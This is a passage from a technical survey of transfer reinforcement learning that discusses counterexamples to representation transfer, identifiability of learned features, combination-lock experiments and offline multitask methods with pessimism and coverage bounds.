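The example satisfies the other assumptions as well as any task could. Random actions visit each of the four pairs of position and action with probability $1/4$, the highest possible value of the coverage constant for four features. The target is an equal mixture of the two source tasks, so it meets even the fixed-combination condition of Cheng and colleagues, with $\alpha_{\max}=1/2$ and $\bar\alpha=1$. The failure therefore does not come from large span coefficients. *The Limits of Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Latent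 Low-rank Structure* proves lower bounds that grow with a coefficient of this kind. More source data can make up for a large coefficient, but it does not help in this example.

The published proof colours only the first-step images and uses the same two end states in both tasks. An agent that knows the tasks share their dynamics could then match B1 with R1, because left leads to the same end state from both. The end states therefore need colours too. The tasks also show different images from the start, whereas RepTransfer assumes a common starting distribution. Adding an opening step that looks the same in every task and sends the agent to either position at random removes this difference without affecting the argument.

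### More source tasks do not help

With $K$ source tasks, each in its own colour, the agent has to label $K$ sets of images. If it labels each set independently at random, all the labellings agree with probability $2^{-(K-1)}$, which is 1 in 512 for ten source tasks.

The loss depends on how the labellings split. Suppose the target shows all ten colours equally often, and the agent has labelled seven one way and three the other. The best policy on these features follows the majority labelling and is wrong on three images out of ten, so it loses 0.3. Averaged over random labellings, the loss with ten colours is about 0.38, and it approaches 0.5 as $K$ grows. If the target mixes only two of the ten colours, their labellings mismatch with probability one half, and when they do the loss is 0.5, as with two source tasks.

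Here a single source task already contains the full hidden dynamics, and a new colour adds images whose labels the agent cannot connect to those of the other images. In regression, by contrast, additional source tasks bring the heads closer to spanning all directions.

Agarwal and colleagues also give a counterexample for supervised learning, where the same assumptions fail for a simpler reason. The inputs are points in the plane, and the source inputs fill two small discs. Two candidate feature maps agree on both discs but disagree on half of the points in a third disc, which contains the target inputs, and none of those points appear in any source task. In a Markov decision process, the span condition excludes this case after the first step, because the source simulators can then produce every state of the target.

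### Agents that the theorem does not cover

The counterexample depends on the restriction to policies of the form $f(\hat\phi,r)$. A target learner that could see the colour of each image would have no difficulty, because it could learn that "position 1" means left in red images and right in blue ones.

This works for any block process whose source tasks have disjoint observations. The agent gives each source task its own copy of the $d$ features and sets a copy to zero on images from other tasks. Within one colour, the learned features are correct up to a linear map, so the target is linear in the $Kd$ combined features. The regret bound of LSVI-UCB grows with the number of features to the power 1.5, so it rises by a factor of $K^{1.5}$, or about 11 for five source tasks, but the agent still learns the target task. The theorem excludes this solution because, in its proof, the pre-training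 algorithm must choose between two candidate maps that have $d$ features each and don't record the colour.

An agent can also keep learning features during deployment, or use another kind of knowledge. *Provably Sample-Efficient RL with Side Information about Latent Dynamics* (2022) studies a target block process where the learner has side information about the hidden dynamics.

An agent that knows the tasks share the same hidden dynamics can often match the labels, too. It fails in this example only because the rules stay the same when both positions and both rooms swap names. If left succeeded 90% of the time from position 1 and right succeeded 80% of the time from position 2, the agent could match the labels by comparing these rates across colours. *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (2026) solves a related problem within a single task. Its learner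 repeatedly re-estimates a model with hidden states, and each estimate lists the states in an arbitrary order. An alignment step reorders them, and the paper proves that after enough rounds only one reordering fits. RepTransfer and its online version cannot use this method as they stand, because they fit a separate head for each source task.

In robotics, researchers often supply the correspondence directly. *UniLatent* (2026) transfers manipulation skills between robots with different bodies. It places both robots in the same pose in a simulator, renders them from the same camera, and uses the image pairs to align the source robot's encoder with the target's. *BIFROST* (2026) trains one encoder on paired histories from the source and target domains. In the two-colour example, a single pair such as (R1, B1) is enough to determine the labels of both positions. *R3L* (2024) notes that earlier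 methods for aligning learned representations rely on such matched samples, which online reinforcement learning does not provide.

### When every observation is reachable

Agarwal and colleagues' own remedy, Theorem 4.2, keeps online access and assumes observational reachability, which Cheng and colleagues had already used in another form. Let $d^\pi_k(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ visits the raw state $s$ and takes action $a$ at a given step of source task $k$. The assumption is that for some $\psi_{\text{raw}}>0$,

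$$d^\pi_k(s,a)\ \ge\ \psi_{\text{raw}}\;\lambda_{\min}\big(\mathbb E_\pi[\phi\phi^\top]\big)$$

for every $s$ and $a$. In the two-colour example the red task never shows a blue image, and $\psi_{\text{raw}}$ is zero.

As written, the inequality must hold for every policy, which is too strong. For example, a policy that always goes left on one image of a hidden state and right on another covers both actions in that hidden state, but it never goes right on the first image. The proof needs the inequality only for the exploratory policies $\pi_k$, which avoid this problem because they take a random action at the step in question. For these policies, $\psi_{\text{raw}}$ in a block process is the smallest probability with which a hidden state produces any one of its images, which is $1/N$ if each hidden state has $N$ equally likely images.

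The algorithm follows $\pi_k$ in each source task, records ordinary transitions, and fits $\hat\phi$ to all of them together. As before, the error in the target is at most the average source error times the ratio of the two tasks' visits to the same state and action. This ratio is at most $1/(\psi_{\text{raw}}\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the coverage constant of $\pi_k$, if the target's visiting density is at most 1 (the bounded density assumption, which always holds when the states are discrete). The regret bound is the same as with simulators. Apart from the episodes for finding $\pi_k$, and up to logarithms and the factor for the size of the model class, the number of episodes per source task is of order

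$$\frac{A^3\alpha_{\max}^2d^5H^7KT}{\psi_{\text{raw}}\,\psi^2}.$$

This bound is $1/(\psi_{\text{raw}}A\,\alpha_{\max}K)$ times the bound on simulator calls. With ten actions, five source tasks and $\alpha_{\max}=1$, the two bounds are equal at 50 images per hidden state. With fewer images, online access has the smaller bound. With 100,000, its bound is 2,000 times the simulator bound. Agarwal and colleagues expect this factor to be prohibitive in most interesting problems.

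Much of this penalty comes from a loose step in the proof, which allows the target to visit a single image with probability 1. A target with a million images usually shows each of them very rarely. Suppose that, in any given hidden state, the target shows no image more than $C$ times as often as a source task does. The ratio of visits is then at most $C/\lambda$, and $C$ replaces $1/\psi_{\text{raw}}$ in the bound, however many images there are. If all tasks generate their images in the same way, $C=1$. Agarwal and colleagues use this ratio to argue that their experiment satisfies the assumption. The bound still requires every source task to show everything the target shows.

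They leave open whether every observation must be reachable. In block processes, much less can be enough. Suppose the red and blue buildings show the same grey image of position 1 in one episode out of a thousand. The grey image behaves like R1 and unlike R2 in the red building, and like B1 and unlike B2 in the blue building. A feature map must give the grey image the same features in both buildings, so a joint fit with two labels has to give R1 and B1 the same label. The agent needs several thousand episodes per building to see enough grey images, but it doesn't need to see blue images in the red building. With many source tasks, it is enough for each task to share a few images with the next.

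Restricting the candidate feature maps has a similar effect. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) focuses on families of block processes whose observations overlap in structured ways, for instance when each observation consists of the hidden state and noise. If the class $\Phi$ contains only maps that ignore colour, it excludes the swapped labelling.

### The combination lock

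Agarwal and colleagues tested both situations on the rich-observation combination lock, a benchmark Misra and colleagues introduced in 2019 to make exploration hard. An episode has 25 steps, each with three hidden states, two good and one bad, and ten actions. Each good state has one correct action, which leads to either good state of the next step with equal probability. Any other action leads to the bad state, from which the agent cannot return to a good one. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it ends in a good state. As a lure, it gets 0.1 with probability one half when it first enters the bad state. Random actions succeed about once in $10^{25}$ episodes.

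Each observation is a vector of 32 numbers, made by encoding the hidden state and the step number, adding Gaussian noise to every entry, and mixing the entries with a fixed matrix. *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* (2023), which uses the same benchmark, notes that the noise allows two hidden states to produce the same observation, so the lock is slightly harder than a true block process.

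In the first experiment, the correct actions of five source locks were drawn independently, and all five locks generated observations in the same way. The target's correct actions at each step came from a randomly chosen source lock. In the second experiment, the hidden dynamics were identical in all tasks, but each source lock's observations occupied a separate block of a longer vector, with zeros elsewhere. Each hidden state of the target used the block of a randomly chosen source lock. The learned features that Agarwal and colleagues plot for this experiment come from two source locks.

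The table gives the average number of target episodes over five random seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets. A lock counted as solved when the agent earned the full reward in five consecutive checks of 50 runs each.

| Features in the target task | Shared observations | Disjoint observations |
|---|---|---|
| True features | 7,048 (165) | 7,336 (271) |
| Pre-trained with simulators | 7,790 (268) | 7,764 (146) |
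| Pre-trained online | 8,006 (295) | not solved |
| From the best single source lock | not solved | not solved |
| Learned on the target by BRIEE | 181,450 (147,600) | 85,000 (14,470) |

With shared observations, pre-training with simulators brought little benefit over pre-training online.

A learner with a single source lock may merge the two good states of a step if they have the same correct action. This should happen at one step in ten, or 2.5 steps per lock on average. Plots of the learned features showed merged states at three, two, two, three and two steps in the five source locks. The target's two good states always had different correct actions, so each merged step halved the best achievable success rate. No step was merged in all five locks, so a joint fit could separate the good states at every step.

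The episode counts don't include the episodes spent on the source tasks. Agarwal and colleagues got the exploratory policies by running BRIEE, the algorithm from *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs*, on every source lock. If each source lock is as hard as the target, the five take about 900,000 episodes, and pre-training saves episodes overall only from the sixth target task on. They also learned the features with a modified version of BRIEE's method, not with the maximum-likelihood fit used in the theorems.

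With disjoint observations, the online version failed even though it had as much source data as the version with simulators. The plots show that it had labelled the hidden states differently in the two source locks. If these labels were random at every step, two good states with different correct actions would share a label at about 15% of the steps. The chance of this never happening in 25 steps would be about 2%, and the best policy using such labels would open the lock in about 14% of episodes on average.

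Agarwal and colleagues take this result as evidence that transfer needs simulators when the tasks do not share observations. But the lock lacks the symmetry their theorem depends on. Two good states with different correct actions can be told apart by those actions, and each state's correct action was the same in every task. An online learner that fitted one hidden transition model to all the source locks could have used the correct actions to match the state labels across locks. The learner in the experiment had separate weights for each source lock, so nothing in its setup made it match them.

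## When the features are determined up to a linear map

The online learner failed on the locks with disjoint observations because nothing in its fit tied the labels in one lock to those in another. What was missing is called identifiability. The features are identifiable up to a linear map if any two feature maps $\phi$ and $\hat\phi$ that fit unlimited data perfectly, each with its own heads, satisfy

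$$\hat\phi(s,a)=M\phi(s,a)\quad\text{for all }(s,a)$$

with one invertible matrix $M$. This is enough for transfer, because a new linear head can absorb $M$.

Identifiability means that all perfect fits agree up to a linear map. It differs from realizability, which means that the learner's class contains at least one perfect fit, and from a sample bound, which says how close the learner gets to a perfect fit with a given amount of data. Even with realizability and unlimited data, the two-colour example has two perfect fits, and no single $M$ maps one to the other.

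*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. Features are statistically identifiable if every training run that reaches the lowest possible loss on unlimited data produces the same features, up to a simple transformation and an error tolerance. They are structurally identifiable if they also match the hidden quantities that generated the data. Transfer theorems rely on the structural kind, because the target task is linear in the true features. If the class contains the true features (realizability), they also reach the lowest loss, so statistically identifiable features match them up to the same transformation and tolerance. Without realizability, all runs may learn the same wrong features.

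A practitioner can test for statistical identifiability by training twice and fitting a linear map between the two sets of features. In the two-colour example, the two runs would disagree half the time. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two runs of the same network may share a bias. Real networks agree only roughly. Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of ResNet-18, a small image classifier. After the best reordering of the features, the average distance between the two copies' features was 0.382 of the diameter of the feature space, and the best linear map reduced it to 0.175.

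### As many independent heads as features

Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations*, study regression with a shared $d$-dimensional representation $\phi$, where task $k$ has labels $\langle w_k,\phi(x)\rangle$ plus Gaussian noise. They assume $d$ source tasks with linearly independent heads $w_k$, and $d$ inputs with linearly independent features. They prove that any other model with $d$ features $\hat\phi$ that makes the same predictions for every task at every input satisfies $\hat\phi=M\phi$ for some invertible matrix $M$.

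The proof takes a few lines. Put the $d$ independent heads into the columns of a matrix $W$, and the other model's heads for the same tasks into $\hat W$. Equal predictions mean that

$$\hat W^\top\hat\phi(x)=W^\top\phi(x)\quad\text{for every }x.$$

To solve for $\hat\phi(x)$, we need $\hat W$ to be invertible. Take the $d$ inputs with independent features, put their true features into the columns of $F$ and their learned features into $\hat F$. Then $\hat W^\top\hat F=W^\top F$. The right-hand side is a product of two invertible matrices, so it is invertible, and a product of square matrices is invertible only if each of them is. So $\hat W$ is invertible, and

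$$\hat\phi(x)=\hat W^{-\top}W^\top\phi(x).$$

The matrix in front of $\phi(x)$ does not depend on $x$, so it is the required $M$.

The features are either determined up to a linear map or they are not, whereas the regression bounds depend on how independent the heads are. The nearly parallel heads $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$ identify two features just as well as perpendicular heads do, but the bound of Du and colleagues requires 200 times as much data for the nearly parallel pair.

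Chen and colleagues state the theorem so that the independent heads may belong to either model, but the proof needs them to belong to the model whose features span all $d$ directions. Let the true features be $(x_1,x_2)$ with heads $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$, and the learned features $(x_1,2x_1)$ with heads $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The predictions agree and the learned heads are perpendicular, but the learned features contain nothing about $x_2$. Their corollary about recovering the true features is not affected, because it requires the true heads to be independent. The example also shows that a learner cannot check task diversity from the heads it has learned.

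If the learned map has more than $d$ features, $\hat W$ is not square and no invertible $M$ exists. But the equation still gives $\phi(x)=W^{-\top}\hat W^\top\hat\phi(x)$, so the true features are a linear function of the learned ones. A linear head on the learned features can therefore represent any linear function of the true features.

### Skills in place of tasks

In *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for an agent that explores without rewards. They study contrastive successor features, an algorithm from Zheng and colleagues (2024). The successor features of a policy are the discounted sum of the features it will collect. For any reward that is linear in the features with weights $z$, the policy's value is the inner product of its successor features with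 $z$.

The algorithm draws a random unit vector $z$ with $d$ entries, called a skill, and gives it to the policy as an extra input. When the observation changes from $o$ to $o'$, the policy earns the reward $(\phi(o')-\phi(o))^\top z$, so it learns to move through the feature space in the direction $z$. At the same time, the agent trains $\phi$ to guess the skill from the two observations, with probabilities

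$$q(z\mid o,o')\ \propto\ p(z)\exp\big((\phi(o')-\phi(o))^\top z\big).$$

The theorem assumes that each observation comes from a hidden state $s$ made up of $d$ numbers, and that different states never produce the same observation. It also assumes the following.

- Combinations of the skills with coefficients that sum to one reach every vector of $d$ numbers. This takes at least $d+1$ skills.
- Every step changes the state by a vector $s'-s$ of length 1. Under skill $z$ its probability density is proportional to $\exp(\kappa\langle z,s'-s\rangle)$, a bell curve on the sphere centred on $z$.
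- Averaged over all skills, the changes are uniform on the sphere.
- The skills are diverse, which means that an ideal observer could infer the skill from $s$ and $s'$.
- Training reaches the best possible $\phi$.

The conclusion is that $\phi(o')-\phi(o)=A(s'-s)$ for some matrix $A$, and from this Reizinger and colleagues deduce that $\phi(o)=As$.

The reason is close to the regression proof. Suppose the current state gives no clue about the skill beyond the change itself. By Bayes' rule, the true probability of a skill is then proportional to $p(z)\exp(\kappa\langle z,s'-s\rangle)$. A perfect guesser matches it, so for any two skills

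$$(\phi(o')-\phi(o))^\top(z_i-z_j)=\kappa\,(s'-s)^\top(z_i-z_j).$$

Each difference between two skills acts as a head, and $d+1$ skills supply $d$ independent heads. Under these assumptions, $A$ is $\kappa$ times the identity. The general matrix comes from the theorem they adapt, which Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved for classifiers in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*. In that setting, the network also has to learn the vectors that represent the classes.

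The assumptions can hold together only approximately. A finite number of bell curves never adds up to a perfectly uniform distribution, and a bell curve makes every change possible under every skill, so no observer can infer the skill with certainty. A robot that stands still also violates the assumptions. The 2025 paper cites plots by Zheng and colleagues as evidence for the bell curves and the uniform average, but these plots show differences between learned features, not between true states, and training itself may produce that shape. The last step of the proof also leaves out a constant, because differences determine the features only up to a fixed offset, $\phi(o)=As+c$. A linear head with an intercept can account for this offset.

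Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues also prove that a policy can be random without being diverse. A policy that acts uniformly at random has the highest possible entropy, but it acts the same way under every skill, so the data contain no information about the skill. They take this as an argument against strong entropy bonuses, which many algorithms use to encourage exploration. The proof covers only a fully random policy, so a modest bonus may do no harm.

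In the experiments, they trained simulated robots with as many features as the true state has numbers, then fitted a linear map from the features to the state and measured $R^2$, the fraction of the state's variance that the map explains. When the agent observed the state directly, $R^2$ was high for the Half Cheetah, Ant and Quadruped robots, both for the features and for their differences. When the agent saw the Quadruped only through camera images, $R^2$ was still high for the features but moderate for the differences. The image result is more informative, because an encoder that receives the state could copy it, and the added skip connections make copying easier. In the Ant environment, a small fixed set of skills lowered $R^2$ and led the agent to visit fewer states.

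### What the policy leaves undetermined

Other recent theorems determine the features from how the state changes over time, without using skills or tasks. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) analyses a training method that pulls the features of successive observations together while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian. Suppose the hidden state is Gaussian and each coordinate has a correlation of $\rho$ from one observation to the next. A feature of degree $k$ then has correlation $\rho^k$, so with $\rho=0.9$ a linear feature has correlation 0.9 and a quadratic one only 0.81. The best features are therefore linear, and the Gaussian constraint makes them a rotation of the state. The paper also proves that, within its class of environments, no other distribution of states gives this guarantee.

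They tested this on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, using camera images. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian, $R^2$ reached 0.95. With images from the episodes of a reinforcement learning policy, it never exceeded 0.5. The policy's data broke several assumptions at once, since the joints also moved at different rates and their angles could wrap around. The experiment does not show which violation lowered $R^2$.

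Some policies also make it impossible to identify the effect of actions from the data. Suppose the true rule is $z'=0.5z+0.3a$ plus noise, and the policy always chooses $a=z$. The data then follow $z'=0.8z$ plus noise. A model that ignores the action fits these data perfectly, but for $a=-z$ it predicts $0.8z$ instead of the correct $0.2z$. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* that, in linear Gaussian systems, any random variation of the actions in every direction removes this ambiguity in principle, provided the data also determine the state.

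When the actions vary only a little, the model remains unreliable in practice. If, for a fixed state, the policy's actions have variance $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ in the direction where they vary least, a model can have squared error $\delta$ on the policy's own data and $\delta/\rho_{\text{tr}}$ on actions with variance 1. With exploration noise of standard deviation 0.1, the second error is 100 times the first. In a low-rank process the features depend on the action as well as the state, so varied actions matter there too. REFUEL and RepTransfer take a random action just before they record a transition.

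### Why the source tasks must overlap

Chen and colleagues require equal predictions for every task at every input, but a source task in reinforcement learning includes only some observations. None of these papers works out how this affects transfer between source tasks. The following argument is not theirs, but it uses only their algebra, applied to one source task at a time.

Let $R_k$ be the set of state-action pairs in the data of source task $k$. Each next state $s'$ supplies its own head $\mu_k(s')$, so one task already contains many regression problems. Suppose these heads point in all $d$ directions. Choose $d$ next states with independent heads and put the true heads into the columns of $U_k$ and the learned ones into $\hat U_k$. A perfect fit means that $U_k^\top\phi=\hat U_k^\top\hat\phi$ on $R_k$, so

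$$\phi(s,a)=A_k\hat\phi(s,a)\quad\text{for }(s,a)\in R_k,\qquad A_k=U_k^{-\top}\hat U_k^\top .$$

Each task has its own matrix. If the heads use fewer than $d$ directions, the argument determines the features only in those directions.

At a pair that appears in both task 1 and task 2, both equations hold, and therefore

$$(A_1-A_2)\,\hat\phi(s,a)=0 .$$

If the learned features of the shared pairs span all $d$ directions, then $A_1=A_2$. If they span fewer, the matrices are guaranteed to agree only on those directions. With more than two tasks, a single matrix holds for all of them if the features of the pairs each task shares with the next span all $d$ directions.

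If $R_1$ and $R_2$ have no pair in common, the learner can choose any invertible $A_1$ and $A_2$ independently, set $\hat\phi=A_k^{-1}\phi$ on $R_k$ and use the heads $A_k^\top\mu_k$. All its predictions are still correct. In the two-colour example, the labels are swapped when one matrix is the identity and the other exchanges the positions. A single grey image excluded the swap there because the learner had only two labellings to choose from. When the learner may choose any matrix, it takes $d$ shared pairs with linearly independent features to force $A_1=A_2$.

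An overlap that is rare or one-sided helps less when the fit is imperfect. Suppose that $A_k\hat\phi$ matches $\phi$ with a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on each task's data, and that the overlap makes up a fraction $p$ of the data. On the overlap alone the error can be as large as $\varepsilon/\sqrt p$. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\hat\phi\hat\phi^\top$ there. The two matrices can then differ, in their effect on a vector of length 1, by up to

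$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{p\lambda}} .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, $p=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.1$, this is 0.2, so the rare overlap has magnified the error 200-fold.

This also explains why the positive theorems work, since cross-sampling and observational reachability both make all the $R_k$ coincide.

### Transfer needs less than identifiability

Suppose some quantity in the target task equals $\langle w,\phi\rangle$. On $R_k$ this is the same as $\langle A_k^\top w,\hat\phi\rangle$. One head on the learned features therefore works in both regions if

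$$A_1^\top w=A_2^\top w ,$$

which is much weaker than $A_1=A_2$. For example, let the learned second feature have the wrong sign on blue images and the right sign on red ones. No single matrix repairs this, so the features are not identifiable. But a target that depends only on the first feature loses nothing, and neither does a target in which every image is red.

Transfer requires only that some head $\tilde\mu$ on the frozen features predicts the target's transitions accurately in the states that the target's policies visit. Agarwal and colleagues prove directly that such a head exists, without first showing that $\hat\phi$ equals a matrix times $\phi$. They bound the error averaged over the states that a policy visits, whereas the tolerance in the definitions of Nelson and colleagues limits the error at practically every input. A representation can therefore transfer even if it merges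 hidden states, contains superfluous features or is wrong on images that never appear.

The Ant experiment also supports the argument, but only indirectly, because it tests how useful the learned skills are, not how well a new linear head works on frozen features. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues measured zero-shot transfer by running many of the skills on a new task, without further training, and recording the best reward. When there were fewer features than the 29 numbers in the state, they no longer identified the state, but transfer was still good. Transfer was generally better with fewer features, although 29 was a local optimum.

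For some uses of a representation, determining the features up to a linear map is not enough. For example, an agent may plan without learning a head, by choosing actions that bring its features closer to those of a goal. Klindt and colleagues prove that this gives the same plan as using the true state if the learned features are a rotation of the state and the costs do not change under rotation. A general linear map can reverse the order of distances. If $M$ multiplies the second feature by 10, a goal at the true offset $(0,1)$ appears to be 10 away and one at $(3,0)$ only 3 away.

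### Recovering each factor separately

A linear map can also mix factors that are useful to keep separate. If the true state consists of position and brightness, the learned features may be their sum and their difference. A new linear head can correct for this, but a learner that knows that only the brightness has changed cannot update just one feature. Causal approaches therefore aim for component-wise identifiability, in which each learned variable is an invertible function of exactly one true variable.

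Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, prove this for the hidden state of a source task under much stronger conditions. The observation and the reward together must be an invertible function of the state and the noise. The learned variables must be independent of one another given the previous state. A gust of wind that pushes a drone up and sideways at once violates this condition, unless the wind is itself one of the variables. A certain set of functions built from the transition probabilities must also be linearly independent at every state. To recover which variables influence which as well, Yang and colleagues assume that every independence in the data reflects a missing causal link.

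In return, the agent can adapt by changing very little. In CoinRun, a platform game, it can re-estimate a single factor when the background colour changes and add new variables when new enemies appear. But the theorem about recovering the changed factor requires linear transitions with additive noise, and a learned starting state equal to the true one. For non-linear transitions, the paper reports only experiments in which the learned factor rose or fell steadily with the true one. *World Action Verifier* (2026) relies on a similar guarantee to infer an agent's action from part of the state. That guarantee requires an invertible observation map and a sparse graph of influences from states and actions to next states.

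Component-wise identifiability is stronger in that it keeps the factors separate, but it does not imply identifiability up to a linear map. For example, the learned variable may be $s_1^3$ when the true one is $s_1$, and a reward that is linear in $s_1$ is not linear in $s_1^3$. A linear head on a frozen representation could therefore fail to fit the reward even if the representation separates all factors perfectly.

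Chen and colleagues avoid this with a second training stage, which starts from the linear recovery described above and leaves only the order and scale of the factors undetermined. In each task some factors cause the label and others are effects of it, and the second stage uses the variation in this division across tasks. The factors must be Gaussian and independent of one another once the label and the task are fixed, and the data must contain $2d+1$ sufficiently different combinations of label and task. With 10 factors that is 21 combinations, which can come from fewer than 21 tasks because the labels vary within a task.

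## Transfer from fixed datasets with gaps

In offline learning, the agent learns from recorded episodes and cannot collect more, either in the source tasks or in the target. For example, a hospital might have to learn a treatment policy from other hospitals' existing records. In this setting, nobody can arrange for the source tasks to overlap. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the people who collected the data usually followed a different policy from the best one, and that the data may contain few examples of the states and actions that matter. In transfer, each source task can have its own gaps.

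### Pessimism in a single task

Suppose a hospital's records contain 1,000 patients who took drug A, of whom 80% recovered, and one patient who took drug B and recovered. An agent that picks the drug with the highest observed recovery rate picks B. A pessimistic agent first subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. If the penalty is one over the square root of the number of patients who took the drug, A scores 0.77 and B scores 0, so it picks A. LSVI-UCB adds such a term instead of subtracting it, because it can try B and learn from the result.

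Pessimism also reduces the coverage that a guarantee needs. Let $\hat V^\pi$ be an estimate that never exceeds the true value $V^\pi$ for any policy, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest estimate. For any other policy $\pi$,

$$V^\pi-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;V^\pi-\hat V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;V^\pi-\hat V^\pi .$$

The agent's policy is therefore worse than $\pi$ by at most the agent's error in estimating the value of $\pi$. Errors in estimating other policies don't affect this bound, so the data only have to cover one good policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this single-policy coverage, as opposed to all-policy coverage. It is also commonly called partial coverage.

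Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, apply this idea to a single low-rank process with unknown features. Their algorithm, CPPO, keeps every model in its class that fits the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It then chooses the policy whose value is highest under the least favourable of these models. If rewards $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ times as much as immediate ones, the loss against a policy $\pi$ is of order

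$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\,\omega\,r\,(\log|\Phi|+\log|\Upsilon|)}{n}} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded transitions, and $\omega$ is the largest ratio between the probability that $\pi$ takes an action and the probability that the recorded policy takes it. The number $r\le d$ counts the feature directions that appear in the data. The relative condition number $C_\pi$ is the largest ratio, over all directions of the true features, between how much $\pi$ visits a direction and how much the data do. In a block process, if $\pi$ reaches a hidden state with some action in half of its episodes and the data contain that pair in one episode out of twenty, the ratio for that pair is 10. The data need not include hidden states that $\pi$ never visits, or every image of the hidden states it does visit.

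The agent can benefit from this without knowing the true features, but searching through all plausible models for the worst one is rarely practical. A later measure, the policy transfer coefficient in *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (2025), includes earlier coverage measures as special cases and gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds.

### One gap in one source task

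Ishfaq, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Multitask Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, extend partial coverage to $K$ source tasks. Their algorithm, MORL, uses maximum likelihood on the data from all tasks to fit one shared feature map and a separate head for each task. It then plans in each task's fitted model, with a larger penalty in feature directions that are rarer in that task's data. Averaged over the source tasks, the resulting policies do nearly as well as any policies that the data cover in the true features. The guarantee also requires that every policy used to collect the data give every action some minimum probability.

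As in REFUEL, the joint fit spreads the feature-class term $\log|\Phi|$ over $K$ tasks, which lowers the bound on the average model error. But three terms in the bound on lost reward grow with the square root of $\log|\Phi|+K\log|\Upsilon|$, and no factor in them shrinks as $K$ grows. With $\log|\Phi|=10{,}000$, $\log|\Upsilon|=100$ and $K=100$, these terms are about 1.4 times as large as for a single task.

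For transfer to a new task, Ishfaq and colleagues return to the fixed-combination and pointwise assumptions of Cheng and colleagues. They also require the recorded policy in every source task to visit every raw state, at every step, with a density of at least $\kappa$. The bound on the target's model error is proportional to $1/\kappa$. If a single hospital almost never sees one kind of patient, $\kappa$ is tiny and the bound becomes useless for all patients, even if the other hospitals have seen thousands of such patients and the target hospital never admits one.

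When the assumptions hold, an agent that can explore the target task without rewards needs about $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes before it can plan for any reward, regardless of the number of actions. Ishfaq and colleagues compare this with $H^5d^4A/\varepsilon^2$ for RAFFLE, which learns the features on the target task. With $d=A=H=10$, RAFFLE's figure is 1,000 times as large.

### How one task can fill another's gap

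Low-rank structure suggests that a gap in one source task need not do harm. Suppose $d=2$, and the features of a treatment $x$ for a certain group of patients are $(0.3,\,0.7)$. The head for recovery is $(0.9,\,0.2)$ at hospital 1 and $(0.6,\,0.1)$ at hospital 2, where care is worse. Treatments that both hospitals use identify both heads and ensure that the features mean the same thing in both places. Hospital 2 has never tried $x$.

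At hospital 1, the records show that $0.3\cdot0.9+0.7\cdot0.2=41\%$ of patients recover after $x$. If the features of every treatment add up to one, a learner can work backwards from 41% to the features $(0.3,\,0.7)$. It can then predict the result at hospital 2:

$$0.3\cdot0.6+0.7\cdot0.1=25\% .$$

Experiments on a related problem show the same effect. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers the rewards behind recorded decisions using a low-rank model shared by all tasks. On states that appeared only in other tasks' data, this model recovered the rewards better than learning each task separately, with 100 to 10,000 decisions per task. In one of the three environments, separate learning nearly caught up at 10,000 decisions. Merging all the data as if it came from one task worked poorly throughout.

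### An error estimate for every state and action

*Offline Multi-task Transfer RL with Representational Penalization* (Bose, Du and Fazel, 2024) replaces the worst-case error with an error estimate for each state and action. It assumes the span condition of Agarwal and colleagues, in which the coefficients vary with the next state. The data may come from any mixture of policies, even ones that changed during collection, as long as each next state follows the task's true transition probabilities.

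Like MORL, their method starts with a joint maximum-likelihood fit. With $n$ recorded episodes per source task, the average squared errors on the $K$ datasets add up to at most $2L/n$, where $L=\log|\Phi|+K\log|\Upsilon|$. To turn this average into a statement about a particular pair $(s,a)$, Bose and colleagues look at nearby data. Let $D_k(\nu)$ be the fraction of task $k$'s data whose features lie within a distance $\nu$ of those of $(s,a)$. The squared error of the fitted model of task $k$ at $(s,a)$ is then at most

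$$2d\nu_k+\frac{\text{average squared error on task }k\text{'s data}}{D_k(\nu_k)} .$$

A wider radius $\nu_k$ brings in more data but makes them less relevant. The algorithm chooses one radius for each task so that the total cost of distance, $2d\sum_k\nu_k$, equals the total cost of scarcity, $2L/(n\min_kD_k(\nu_k))$. The smallest fraction at these radii is the effective occupancy density $D(s,a)$. Theorem 1 states that some head on the frozen features predicts the target's transitions at $(s,a)$ with an error of at most

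$$\epsilon(s,a)=2\alpha_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{K\,L}{n\,D(s,a)}} .$$

Distance depends on the feature map, and the true map is unknown, so Bose and colleagues take the smallest count over all candidate maps. The agent can compute this count if it knows an upper bound on $\alpha_{\max}$, although the computation is very difficult when the class of maps is large.

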